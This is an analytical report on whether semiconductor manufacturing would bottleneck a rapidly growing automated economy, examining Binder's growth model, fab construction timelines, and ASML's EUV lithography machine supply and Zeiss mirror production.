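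Giving each sector its own delay barely changes the growth rate, which is 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the simpler method with a comparable pair of delays. Most of the slowdown comes from ordinary buildings, because the economy needs so many of them.

Binder deliberately leaves out the time that orders spend in a queue. A power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, but customers may wait years for one. In an economy that grows steadily in the best proportions, transformer factories grow as fast as demand, so a queue of that length would not persist and only the three months of work would remain.

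That reasoning is sound for steady growth but not for the transition. A queue is a sign that something is scarce now, and removing the scarcity takes real investment and time. The transition model in Part 2 limits each sector to its installed capacity, but it has only 71 sectors, and chips share one with computers, phones and measuring instruments. A shortage of one kind of chip-making machine would show up in the model only if it held back that whole sector.

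### Faster growth needs more chips

Two further results suggest that chips would matter more if the rest of the economy grew faster. In Part 3, Binder allows production to change without new technology. The automated economy eliminates offices, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and uses more labour-intensive methods because labour is now cheap. Binder puts the growth rate at between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling every four to eight months.

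"Labour" in this economy means robots and computing. A 1947 steel mill used less capital per ton of steel than a modern one but employed more people, so an automated version would need more robots and computing for the same output. Binder finds that labour-intensive methods increase reliance on robots and computing, which then add to the delays. The extra speed from these methods comes partly from making heavy industry more dependent on chips.

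This approach does not improve chip production. Binder found 97 sectors, such as electricity and aluminium, whose products were similar enough across the decades to allow a choice between old and new methods. The older tables have no production method for computing or robots, so in the calculation a 2017-style industry has to make all the computing and robots, including those used in older-style factories. If a future constraint on chips were tighter than the 2017 data indicate, these faster economies would reach it sooner.

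Part 4 addresses the energy limit with a solar power system designed to reproduce itself quickly. Its panels are thin plastic films that last one year instead of about twenty-five, and batteries based on iron ore store power for the night. The design needs some technology that nobody yet makes at scale, most notably a new type of solar cell. The system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, including its storage and 1,000 km power lines. Binder estimates a doubling time of at least 16 days after including the energy needed to build the factories and the time needed to build and supply them.

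One of those factories is a fab that makes the silicon switches the power system needs to convert the panels' current to a higher voltage. Binder estimates that the fab would have to run for 151 days before the energy passing through it equalled the energy that went into building it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days. Of the ten largest items on the list, only the fleet of machines that installs the equipment takes longer than the fab, at 242 days.

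The fab accounts for about 1% of the energy spent directly on the power system but 11% of the energy spent building its factories. The fab's share rises as the economy grows faster, because a plant that must recover its construction energy within weeks cannot spread that energy over many years of output. The fab is still not the main limit on growth, since if it took ten times as much energy to build, the doubling time before construction delays would rise from 13 days to about 16.

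These are design targets. Binder produced them by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, specify the lightest plant that could do each job for a year. On a comparable measure, the actual US semiconductor industry of 2017 needs 235 days. Energy is also a poor guide to how hard a fab is to reproduce. A lithography machine contains modest amounts of metal and glass, and most of its cost comes from making precise parts and getting them to work together.

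The switches are also much simpler than leading-edge processors. Modern equipment often uses silicon carbide, but silicon carbide crystals of sufficient quality grow too slowly for an economy that doubles every few weeks. Binder therefore chose ordinary silicon and accepted a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy. Engineers can get round a slow input in this way by using more material, but here it was possible only because an older technology that is faster to make could do the same job.

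At the end of Part 4, Binder concludes that mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that vehicles, robots and silicon chips might. These products need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and Binder finds their limits harder to work out from basic physics. The series therefore leaves chips as an open question, even though its payback table puts computing among the fastest sectors.

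### The dispute over chips

The question had come up earlier, in an exchange between Binder and a reader in the comments on Part 1. The reader thought leading-edge chips were a plausible bottleneck but, all things considered, unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. The two disagreed about how much confidence Binder's calculation could justify.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, had replied that extra investment in such a small sector would make up for its long lead times. Chips' share of capital stays small even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, so more chip capacity would be affordable. In Binder's model, being able to afford more capacity is enough to expand it, because doubling the inputs always doubles the output.

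The reader doubted that last step, in which "massively increased spending" quickly enlarges a very complex sector. Whether it can depends on engineers, suppliers and machines. Input-output tables cannot show this, since they record what an industry bought in a normal year, not what happened when it tried to grow tenfold. The reader also pointed to recent experience, and expected chips to soon limit the growth of AI more than money or energy would.

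djbinder attached a condition to the claim as well. The AI that replaces workers must need about as much computing as a human brain is thought to perform. If it needed a thousand times more, chips could be a strong drag on growth, although Binder expected that problem to fade as AI became cheaper to run. The amount of computing per worker therefore matters a great deal to the dispute, and estimates of it vary widely.

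Binder promised to look for chips within a larger sector. Parts 3 and 4 partly do this by giving fabs their own delays and listing a payback time for computing. Neither part separates leading-edge chips from older ones or includes lithography machine makers as a sector.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the feedback loops through which AI could lead to better AI. It concludes that software improvements have the shortest time lags and chip production probably has the longest. This does not contradict Binder's payback table, which ignores delays.

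### What the tables cannot show

A sector's average growth can hide a bottleneck. Suppose a machinery sector sells $100 billion of goods a year, including $1 billion of one machine that every new fab needs. The makers of that machine cannot expand, while all the others double their output. The sector's sales rise to $199 billion, nearly double, but the number of new fabs that can open each year does not change.

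The real case is close to this, because only ASML makes EUV machines. The tables measure machinery only in dollars, and spare capacity for one product in a line can meet demand for any other product in that line.

A more detailed table would help only a little. The official US industry classification has a code for semiconductor machinery, so that industry's sales can be separated from those of other machine builders. But Binder's capital data cover only around 70 industries and 60 types of asset, so chip-making tools fall into a broad group of special-purpose industrial machines. Each of the 398 sectors also takes its ratio of capital to output from the larger industry it belongs to, so in the model a chip fab needs only as much equipment per dollar of sales as the average maker of computers and electronics.

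That ratio is probably too low for fabs, which are among the most expensive factories in the world. Tripling the equipment per dollar of chips would at most roughly triple their payback time, to 90 days or less, and leave a ceiling of about 4 per year. So the error is unlikely to overturn Binder's result for chips as a whole. But correcting an average ratio would not reveal a single supplier that cannot expand.

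Comparing coarse and detailed tables can give false reassurance. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 countries using international tables with 45 sectors. The growth rate for the United States was 0.54, compared with 0.61 using 398 sectors, and Binder attributes the gap to averaging. Finer data let the model shift production towards the faster industries within each group. But neither table is detailed enough to have a separate line for a machine that every fab needs and only one company makes, and adding one could lower the estimate.

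The Netherlands, where ASML is based, has a growth rate of 0.64 in the same comparison, a little higher than that of the United States, and its figures show no sign of a possible bottleneck there. The American tables have a related gap because Binder assumes an economy without trade, so imported lithography machines are treated as if American factories made them by the same methods as similar goods. The tables also describe 2017, before chipmakers used EUV in volume production.

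These gaps affect Binder's two main results differently. The steady growth rate would still hold if the makers of chip tools could eventually expand like any other manufacturer, since a few very expensive machines add little to the total cost of an economy. The gaps matter more for the forecast of electricity doubling in about four years, because it depends on how much equipment the economy can produce at the start. If new power stations and factories need chips that existing fabs cannot supply, the delay would come before the first doubling, the period for which the model has the least detail about chips.

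## How long does a chip factory take to build?

A leading-edge fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to high-volume production. C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, gave those figures in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said a new process node takes five to seven years from development to volume production. A self-replicating industrial base that copied an existing type of fab could skip development and reach high-volume production three to five years after groundbreaking.

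### From empty site to full output

A fab needs a large plot on ground that hardly vibrates, and steady supplies of water and power. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) cites estimates of about 19 million litres of water a day and, for leading-edge fabs, as much electricity as 50,000 homes use. Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, estimates that the permits and design work needed before construction can start take six months in Taiwan and fourteen in the United States, with some of the paperwork continuing during construction (Tom's Hardware, *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*).

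Construction takes 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States, by the same estimates. Builders work 30 to 40 million hours and use 83,000 tons of steel and about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete. Inside the shell they fit out the cleanroom, a hall of perhaps 40,000 square metres. Filters keep its air almost free of dust, because a single particle can ruin a chip. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix broke ground on its first fab at Yongin in February 2025 and aims to finish the first cleanroom by February 2027 (Han 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). The fab will have three production floors instead of the usual one.

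Workers then install the machines, which the industry calls tools, in the cleanroom. A typical fab has about 2,000 tools, and a single EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers. Each tool needs around 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals, cooling water and exhaust, or roughly 100,000 connections in total, most of which have to be leak-tight and extremely clean.

TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026. In October crews were still installing tools, and TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of that month's earnings call. The expected gap between finishing the building and volume production was therefore at least 15 months, even after TSMC had brought the date forward.

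During qualification, engineers run test wafers through each tool and adjust it until the results fall within tight limits. They then do the same for the whole sequence of steps. In Arizona, engineers have nine to eleven months, between October 2026 and the planned start of volume production, to finish installation, complete qualification and produce the first wafers.

An advanced wafer takes about 90 days to make because a fab must build a chip's layers one after another and wafers wait in line for busy machines. This slows the yield ramp, since engineers who change an early step may not see the full effect on finished chips for three months. If each change depends on the results of the last, they can fit in only about four rounds a year. In practice, they run batches with different settings in parallel and test wafers partway through.

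Chipmakers also start learning how to make chips on a new node long before a fab opens. TSMC plans volume production of its next node, A14, for 2028, and by July 2026 close to 90% of A14's test memory blocks worked. Production still ramps up slowly. TSMC's 2 nm node entered high-volume production at the end of 2025, and two quarters later it brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for the older 3 nm node. Part of that gap comes from the number of fabs each node has, so the gap overstates the effect of yield.

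### Why a car factory goes up faster

The average new fab takes 682 days from the start of construction to production, about four times as long as Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 days. VerWey calculated the average from 635 projects worldwide between 1990 and 2020.

The two figures have different endpoints, but a car factory is still faster to build than a fab. It needs no cleanroom and no floor isolated from the vibration of passing trucks, and its machines need far fewer pipes. Workers can find a badly fitted door the same day, whereas a fab may need months to trace a fault. A car factory can also open with half its lines missing if it buys those parts from suppliers or assembles them by hand. A fab has less room to do this, because a wafer that has gone through only nine-tenths of its steps is worth very little.

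Larger fabs don't seem to take much longer to build. VerWey found that for fabs that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, regional average construction times ranged from 655 to 731 days, close to the average for all fabs. If that holds, an industrial base could build bigger fabs without much longer waits for each one. However, all of these large fabs were in Asia, and most were in China.

### Fast and slow countries

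| Place | Time before construction can start | Construction | Average time from start of construction to production, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | no estimate | no estimate | 584 days |
| South Korea | no estimate | no estimate | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 654 days |
| Europe, including Germany | 10 months | 24 months | 690 days (with the Middle East) |
| China | no estimate | no estimate | 701 days |
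| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 736 days (all of the Americas) |
| South-East Asia | 7 months | 16 months | 781 days |

The first two columns of figures are Exyte's estimates for a present-day project, and the last is VerWey's average, which excludes the time for permits. South-East Asia is second fastest in one source and slowest in the other. Thirty-year averages mix very different fabs, so a difference of a month or two means little.

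VerWey found that the average fab in the United States took 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. In China, the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the number of projects rose from 75 to 95. Countries that build many fabs may get better at it, though companies also choose to build where building is already quick.

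Build times for TSMC's own fabs vary by a similar amount. According to the news site Focus Taiwan, TSMC started its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and began commercial production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported a one-year delay during the project. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024, but it was easier to build because it makes older types of chip. TSMC has since decided to use 3 nm technology in its second Kumamoto fab and plans volume production there in 2028.

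### What the money buys

A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the structure accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion, according to Exyte. TSMC's first three Arizona fabs come to about $22 billion each. VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40% of the cost, so the remaining 60 to 80% goes mostly to tools and their installation. Construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while equipment costs about the same.

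This split matters for growth because the expensive part comes late. Suppose a fab reaches volume production 30 months after groundbreaking, and the builders spend a quarter of the money evenly over the first 18 months and the rest on tools that arrive over the next six. The money is then tied up for an average of only about 12 months before it earns anything. Binder shortens construction delays for the same reason. However, toolmakers spend money on each machine long before they deliver it, so part of the delay shifts to them.

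### The rush of 2026

Fab construction in 2026 is a useful test of how much money can speed up building, because demand for AI chips has left little doubt that new capacity will sell. TSMC raised its capital budget for the year from at most $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. By October it had nearly 25 projects under way, including 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging planned in Taiwan over the next few years. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still expected supply to stay very tight through 2027 because new fabs take time to build.

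Meanwhile, TSMC is getting more production from its existing buildings. It converts 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, and it is closing two old fabs and will use the space for leading-edge work. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab at Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, much less than Wei's rule of thumb, presumably because the site or the shell was already partly ready.

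Memory makers are worse off. DRAM is the main working memory of computers, and AI processors use a fast, stacked form of it called high-bandwidth memory. Customers are getting about half the DRAM they ask for, according to the head of Micron's Japanese business, quoted in EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Each new generation of DRAM now adds fewer extra bits per wafer than the last, so makers need more wafers to keep up, and more cleanroom space to process them.

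Memory makers lack cleanroom space. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it was investing in new cleanrooms, but it will not move equipment into its new Hiroshima fab until the second half of 2028. It poured the first concrete at its site in Clay, New York, in July 2026, according to *Micron's US$250 billion memory push sharpens three-way race* (Hsiao, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix expect shortages to last for years despite higher spending, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026). So heavy spending has shortened schedules by months in some places but has not produced much new capacity within the first year or two.

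### Which delays would remain

The delays have five main causes, and full automation would affect them very differently.

| Cause | What it holds up | With full automation and round-the-clock work |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Site, permits, water and power supply | Remains unless governments change the rules |
| Labour | Shell, cleanroom, utilities, tool installation | Mostly disappears |
| Tool queues | Tool delivery | Remain until toolmakers expand |
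| Caution about demand | The decision to build and to order tools | Mostly disappears if the base plans its own growth |
| Physics | Concrete, cleanliness, wafer cycle, yield learning | Remains, though perhaps for less time |

Permits for larger American fabs can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 presidential advisory report cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. The main obstacle has been the Clean Air Act permits required before construction, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. AI could prepare the applications faster, but the waiting periods are a political choice, and the United States has already exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessments. Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy assume no regulatory delay, which is a strong assumption for factories that use large amounts of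 toxic chemicals.

Automation would most directly remove delays caused by labour. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that few American builders have experience with these projects, because the country had built no large fabs for more than 20 years. Exyte attributes much of Taiwan's advantage to experienced crews who need fewer detailed drawings and build around the clock. Thirty-five million hours of work would occupy about 8,400 people on 40-hour weeks for two years. The same number of robots, working day and night at the same pace, would finish in under six months if no task had to wait for another. Many do, because crews cannot fit out a cleanroom before it has a roof or connect a tool before it arrives.

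TSMC does not foresee a shortage of tools for its own plans because it arranges deliveries with suppliers well in advance, though in April Wei described trying very hard to get equipment sooner. Ordering ahead works for a company that expands by a planned amount, but it would work much less well if every chipmaker tried to multiply its orders at once. A queue would most obviously form for lithography machines.

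Caution about demand has probably slowed the industry more than most accounts of construction suggest. A fab that opens into a glut can lose billions, and some investors already fear one (Wang 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target, and it made an exception only when AI demand for 3 nm chips outran supply. The clearest evidence is that SK Hynix has brought forward the timeline for its whole Yongin cluster by 12 years (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*), which it could not have done if construction had been setting the old schedule. Next year's chip demand would be roughly predictable in an industrial base that reinvested its own output, though competing firms in an automated economy would still have to guess what their rivals were building.

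Physical delays are harder to remove. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, although builders can use prefabricated parts and start other work sooner. A cleanroom has to run for a while before its air is clean enough. The factory then has to go through the 90-day wafer cycle and the yield learning that depends on it. AI might shorten both by cutting the time wafers spend waiting and learning more from each test, but it could not eliminate either.

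### How fast capacity has grown

World capacity for making wafers has grown slowly for an industry known for speed. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecast growth of 6% for 2024 and 7% for 2025. At those rates, capacity would double in 10 to 12 years. The Samsung engineer's figure of 14% a year for advanced chips would double capacity in a little over five years.

Some parts of the industry grow much faster. TSMC plans to raise capacity for its 2 nm family by 70% a year through 2028, according to Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*. That would double capacity every 16 months, but from a small base. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. A good part of this growth came from better chips, as performance per chip has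 risen about 1.6-fold a year. Chipmakers also gave AI a larger share of their existing wafer capacity, which can continue only until AI uses all of it.

The slow overall growth is weak evidence of a ceiling on the pace of expansion, because chipmakers expanded only as fast as they expected sales to grow. If fabs take two years to build and capacity doubles every 11 years, about one fab is under construction for every seven or eight in operation. Doubling every year would require three under construction for every one in operation, a ratio more than 20 times as high. Robots might supply the construction labor, but each fab would also need its 2,000 tools, including lithography machines.

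## What limits the supply of lithography machines?

ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, and every company that wants a new leading-edge fab must draw on that supply. It plans to build 30% more in 2027 and may add another 30% in 2028, but it expects to fall short of demand in both years. Some of the parts are very hard to make, but ASML and most of its suppliers also did not expect this much demand until late 2025 and had not prepared for it.

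### From tin droplets to a printed wafer

The finest line a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light. ASML's *Strategic report*, the opening part of its annual report for 2025, gives the standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the printing process, and 0.3 is a demanding but realistic value. At that value, a standard EUV machine (13.5 nm, NA 0.33) can print lines about 12 nm wide. The best DUV machines (193 nm, NA 1.35) reach about 43 nm, and fabs have to print a layer in several passes to get finer lines from them. ASML's newer "high-NA" EUV machines, with an NA of 0.55, reach about 7 nm, and the company expects chipmakers to start using them in volume production in 2027.

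The short wavelength of EUV light causes most of the difficulty. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine sends it through a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Lamps and ordinary lasers cannot produce enough of it, so the machine makes it from tin.

Inside the light source, a nozzle shoots out tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and a powerful laser hits each one in flight. According to Patel, two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape and a third heats it until it gives off light at 13.5 nm. A curved mirror called the collector directs this light into the rest of the machine. Tin from the blasts slowly dirties the collector, so fabs periodically have to stop the machine to clean or replace the collector.

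The next few mirrors shape the light and send it to the mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. In an EUV machine the mask is also a mirror, with the pattern drawn in a material that absorbs light. Six more mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, where the light changes a sensitive coating.

Each of these mirrors reflects at most about 70% of the light, so only about 2% is left after ten mirrors and the mask. The machine's speed therefore depends heavily on the power of its light source, which Patel expects to rise from 500 watts to 1,000.

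The light covers a thin strip at a time. The stages that hold the mask and the wafer sweep in opposite directions until the machine has printed a field of 26 by 33 mm, and then the wafer moves to the next field. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour, or about 16 seconds per wafer. A wafer holds roughly 80 fields, which leaves about a fifth of a second for each. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity.

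Each printed layer also has to line up with the layers beneath it. The accuracy of this alignment is called overlay, and Patel puts the tolerance at about 3 nm. Ten independent errors of 1 nm each combine to about 3 nm, so each moving part has to be accurate to less than a nanometre. A wafer made on a 3 nm process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with EUV, and other machines heat, coat and etch it between rounds.

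### Why the mirrors are slow to make

Carl Zeiss SMT, a German optics company, makes all the mirrors. They normally consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, not molybdenum and ruthenium as Patel recalled in the interview. Ruthenium usually serves only as a thin protective cap. Each pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, half the wavelength of the light, so that the weak reflections from 40 or 50 pairs reinforce one another.

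A mirror starts as a block of glass that hardly expands when it warms up. Opticians grind and polish it to roughly the right curve, then measure the surface with an interferometer, which compares light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam to map the high and low spots. An ion beam knocks atoms off the high spots, and the opticians measure again, repeating the cycle until the errors are small enough. Next, a coating machine deposits the layers one by one in a vacuum, and each layer must have the right thickness everywhere on the curved surface. Zeiss then measures the finished mirror again before aligning it with the others.

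By a common rule in optics, each of the six mirrors that form the image in an EUV machine must be accurate to about 0.2 nm, roughly the width of an atom, for the image to be nearly perfect. The rule requires the average error in the light wave to stay below a fourteenth of the wavelength, which for EUV is about 1 nm. A bump on a mirror counts double because light travels to the surface and back, and the random errors of six mirrors combine to about 2.4 times the error of one. Lithography needs images several times better than the rule requires. For DUV light at 193 nm, the same calculation gives a tolerance 14 times looser.

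Measuring the mirrors is a large part of the problem. An instrument that checks a surface to a fraction of an atom's width must be at least that steady, and a slight vibration or temperature change can spoil a reading. Each correction depends on the last measurement, so extra staff cannot shorten the work on one mirror by much.

Zeiss can work on more mirrors at once, so output can grow as fast as the company can add polishing and measuring stations. But each station needs instruments almost as unusual as the mirrors.

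Zeiss also makes very few mirrors. Patel thinks each machine has about 18, though light reflects off only about ten on its way to the wafer. At 65 machines a year, that means roughly 650 to 1,200 mirrors. Patel calls the work "quite artisanal". With so few to make, Zeiss has little reason to develop the kind of automated production line that makes camera lenses by the million.

### One maker and one optics supplier

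ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and rebuilds and retests it in the fab. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, using a laser from the German company Trumpf. The mask stage comes from Connecticut and the wafer stage from Europe. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and Patel estimates that the whole chain, including the suppliers' own suppliers, has more than ten thousand.

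ASML depends more on Zeiss than on any other supplier. The financial figures here come from Jason's *ASML FY2025 Annual Report Visualization* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the annual report. ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods from Zeiss in 2025, 13% more than the year before. It owns 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-optics business and had lent it €1.9 billion by the end of 2025. The latest loans are meant to pay for new plant and equipment. ASML considers a second supplier uneconomic for parts this complex, and it warns investors that it could hardly do business if Zeiss failed to maintain or expand its capacity.

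ASML also depends on Zeiss for the lenses in its DUV machines. DUV machines print about 50 of the 70 layers on a 3 nm wafer and every layer of most mature chips, so an industrial base without leading-edge chips would still need them. Canon and Nikon in Japan also make DUV machines, so a DUV shortage would be easier to work around than an EUV shortage.

The know-how is hard to copy as well. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 machines in the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still in use. To keep them running until at least 2035, its engineers have had to recover lost documents, reverse-engineer parts and redesign electronics that suppliers no longer make, while the people who knew the machines retire. ASML can lose track of how its own older machines work, so a newcomer could not expect to copy an EUV machine from drawings alone. China is trying to develop its own EUV machines, and Patel expects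 it to have some working by 2030, but not many.

### How many machines a gigawatt of AI chips needs

Patel argues that EUV machines will be the tightest limit on AI computing by 2030. The calculation starts with the wafers needed to make enough chips to fill a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power. With Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, that takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM memory.

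Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. Patel puts the total at about 2 million once he adds the other wafers, which implies roughly five exposures for each memory wafer. He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines per gigawatt. He forecasts about 700 machines by the end of the decade, up from today's 250 to 300, with 70 added in 2026, 80 in 2027, and about 100 a year by 2030. That would be enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

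The result is an upper limit only in that it gives all 700 machines to AI, although phones, laptops and ordinary servers need some of them. Patel also leaves out any improvement in the machines to keep the calculation simple. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | AI chips per year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 200 GW |
| Only half of the machines work on AI chips | 100 GW |
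| Machines average 150 wafers an hour | 400 GW |
| Machines average 220 wafers an hour, the rated speed | about 590 GW |
| ASML raises output by 30% every year to 2030 | about 250 GW |

Throughput makes the biggest difference. The rated throughput of 220 wafers an hour is nearly three times Patel's figure. Fabs cannot reach it on every layer, because the rating is based on a modest dose of light and many layers need more. Older machines are also slower. But even a fleet average of 150 wafers an hour would double the limit with no extra machines.

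Upgrades can bring some of the improvement to machines that fabs already own. In 2025 ASML upgraded some machines in customers' fabs to the full 220 wafers an hour, 37% faster than the previous model. A 37% gain across 275 installed machines would add about as much capacity as 100 new ones, more than ASML can build in 2026. The actual gain will be smaller because not every old machine can take every upgrade. Sales of servicing and upgrades came to €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

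Patel's limit is also stated in electric power rather than computing. If each new generation of chips does more computing per watt, 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030 will do far more computing than 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips.

Still, AI companies' planned or projected demand is more than Patel's 700 machines could supply. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants about 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about the same. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space. The total is about 256 gigawatts a year.

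### Thirty per cent more machines each year

ASML (2026) said in its July results that it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028. It had the same plans for its best DUV machines, starting from a capacity of about 130.

Output that rises by 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, a continuous growth rate (r) of 0.26. Binder's automated economy, with plants running around the clock, has a growth rate of 0.79. If advanced chips were essential to that economy and lithography machines never got faster, its growth rate would have to fall to 0.26, a third of what it was.

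However, the number of wafers fabs can print depends on how many machines are in use, not on how many are made each year. The table starts from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range. Its last two years assume that ASML keeps growing by 30%, which it has not promised.

| Year | New standard EUV machines | Installed at the end of the year | Growth of the installed stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
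| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 143 | 678 | 27% |
| 2030 | 186 | 864 | 27% |

The stock of lithography machines takes about three years to double, a little longer than output does. Almost no machines are retired in that time, since about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If throughput per machine also rose by 8% a year, or about 37% over four years, then 25% more machines each year would increase printing capacity by 35% a year, doubling it in 2.3 years.

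When the installed stock of machines is large, it takes time to double even if production rises quickly. If ASML could double its output every year from now on, to 130 machines in 2027 and 260 in 2028, the stock would still take about 2.3 years to double for the first time, because the first year's 65 machines are a small addition to the existing 275. After that, the stock would soon double almost every year.

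Yearly doubling would also require many more unfinished machines. The Samsung engineer cited earlier says the wait for an EUV machine is 12 to 18 months. If all 18 months were spent making the machine and its parts, a stock that doubles every year would need 1.8 machines in production for every one in use, or about 500 today. At ASML's present output, about 100 would be in production.

### The price gap

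Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the roughly $50 billion cost of the gigawatt data centre they supply.

Even that overstates their share, because the same machines supply another gigawatt each year. Over ten years of use, their purchase price is about $120 million per gigawatt, or 0.24% of the cost of the data centre. If ASML charged ten times as much, a data centre would cost about 2% more. Servicing and interest would add to this, but the machines would still be a small share of the cost.

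Sales of EUV machines are small compared with investment by big technology companies. ASML's EUV machines brought in $13.8 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In March 2026, forecasts put that year's investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $600 billion.

When something so cheap relative to its value is in short supply, its price should normally rise. Higher prices would pay for new factories and make it worthwhile for Zeiss and its suppliers to expand. Patel says ASML has not taken advantage of its position. An EUV machine once cost about $150 million and is projected to cost $400 million in 2028, but Patel thinks the machines have improved by at least as much. The shortage has instead led to long order books and many upgrades, and suppliers further up the chain receive only part of what their products are worth to the final buyer.

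The buyers have the money, and so does ASML. In 2025 it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks and spent €1.6 billion on capital investment, according to Jason's summary. Either ASML could not usefully spend more on expansion, or it did not think it would need to.

### Caution about demand

ASML's forecasts before the boom suggest the second explanation. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. It now expects 2026 sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, more than a third above 2025's €32.7 billion.

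ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, admits in the annual report that the company at first expected AI to bring orders from only some of its customers. In its full-year 2025 results, ASML said that many customers had become confident only "in the last months" that demand for AI would last. They then raised their plans and placed record orders.

It is reasonable for any one company to be cautious about adding capacity. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that ASML has to commit resources long before it delivers a machine, while its customers' forecasts can still change. Customers who are interested in ordering for 2029 have not yet committed to buy. The chip industry has been through many booms and slumps, and a supplier that builds a factory for a boom may have to pay for it during a slump.

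Caution also accumulates along the supply chain. According to Patel, AI companies know how many chips they need, Nvidia builds slightly fewer, and each supplier further up trims the figure again or even halves it. If a chip designer, a chipmaker and ASML each cut the forecast by 10%, Zeiss, which takes the longest to expand, prepares for only 73% of the original demand.

The limit Patel described probably depended partly on ASML's confidence in future orders. In March 2026 he said that even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Four months later, ASML was considering about 110 for 2028. The technology had hardly changed, but ASML had become more confident about its orders. The 2028 plan was still tentative in July, so Patel may still be right about how hard such an expansion is to carry out.

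### What confidence alone could not fix

By October 2026 there was little doubt about demand, so the remaining delay is easier to attribute to the work of adding capacity. ASML announced that its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. According to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), Fouquet said "So we have to do more" and spoke of adding capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond".

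ASML did not raise its target for 2027, although it had full order books and cash in the bank. It apparently could not deliver many more machines in the next 15 months beyond the 30% increase it had already planned. That fits the lead time of 12 to 18 months that the Samsung engineer gave, and it is what one would expect if Zeiss and other suppliers had to start on the mirrors and modules for 2027 during 2026.

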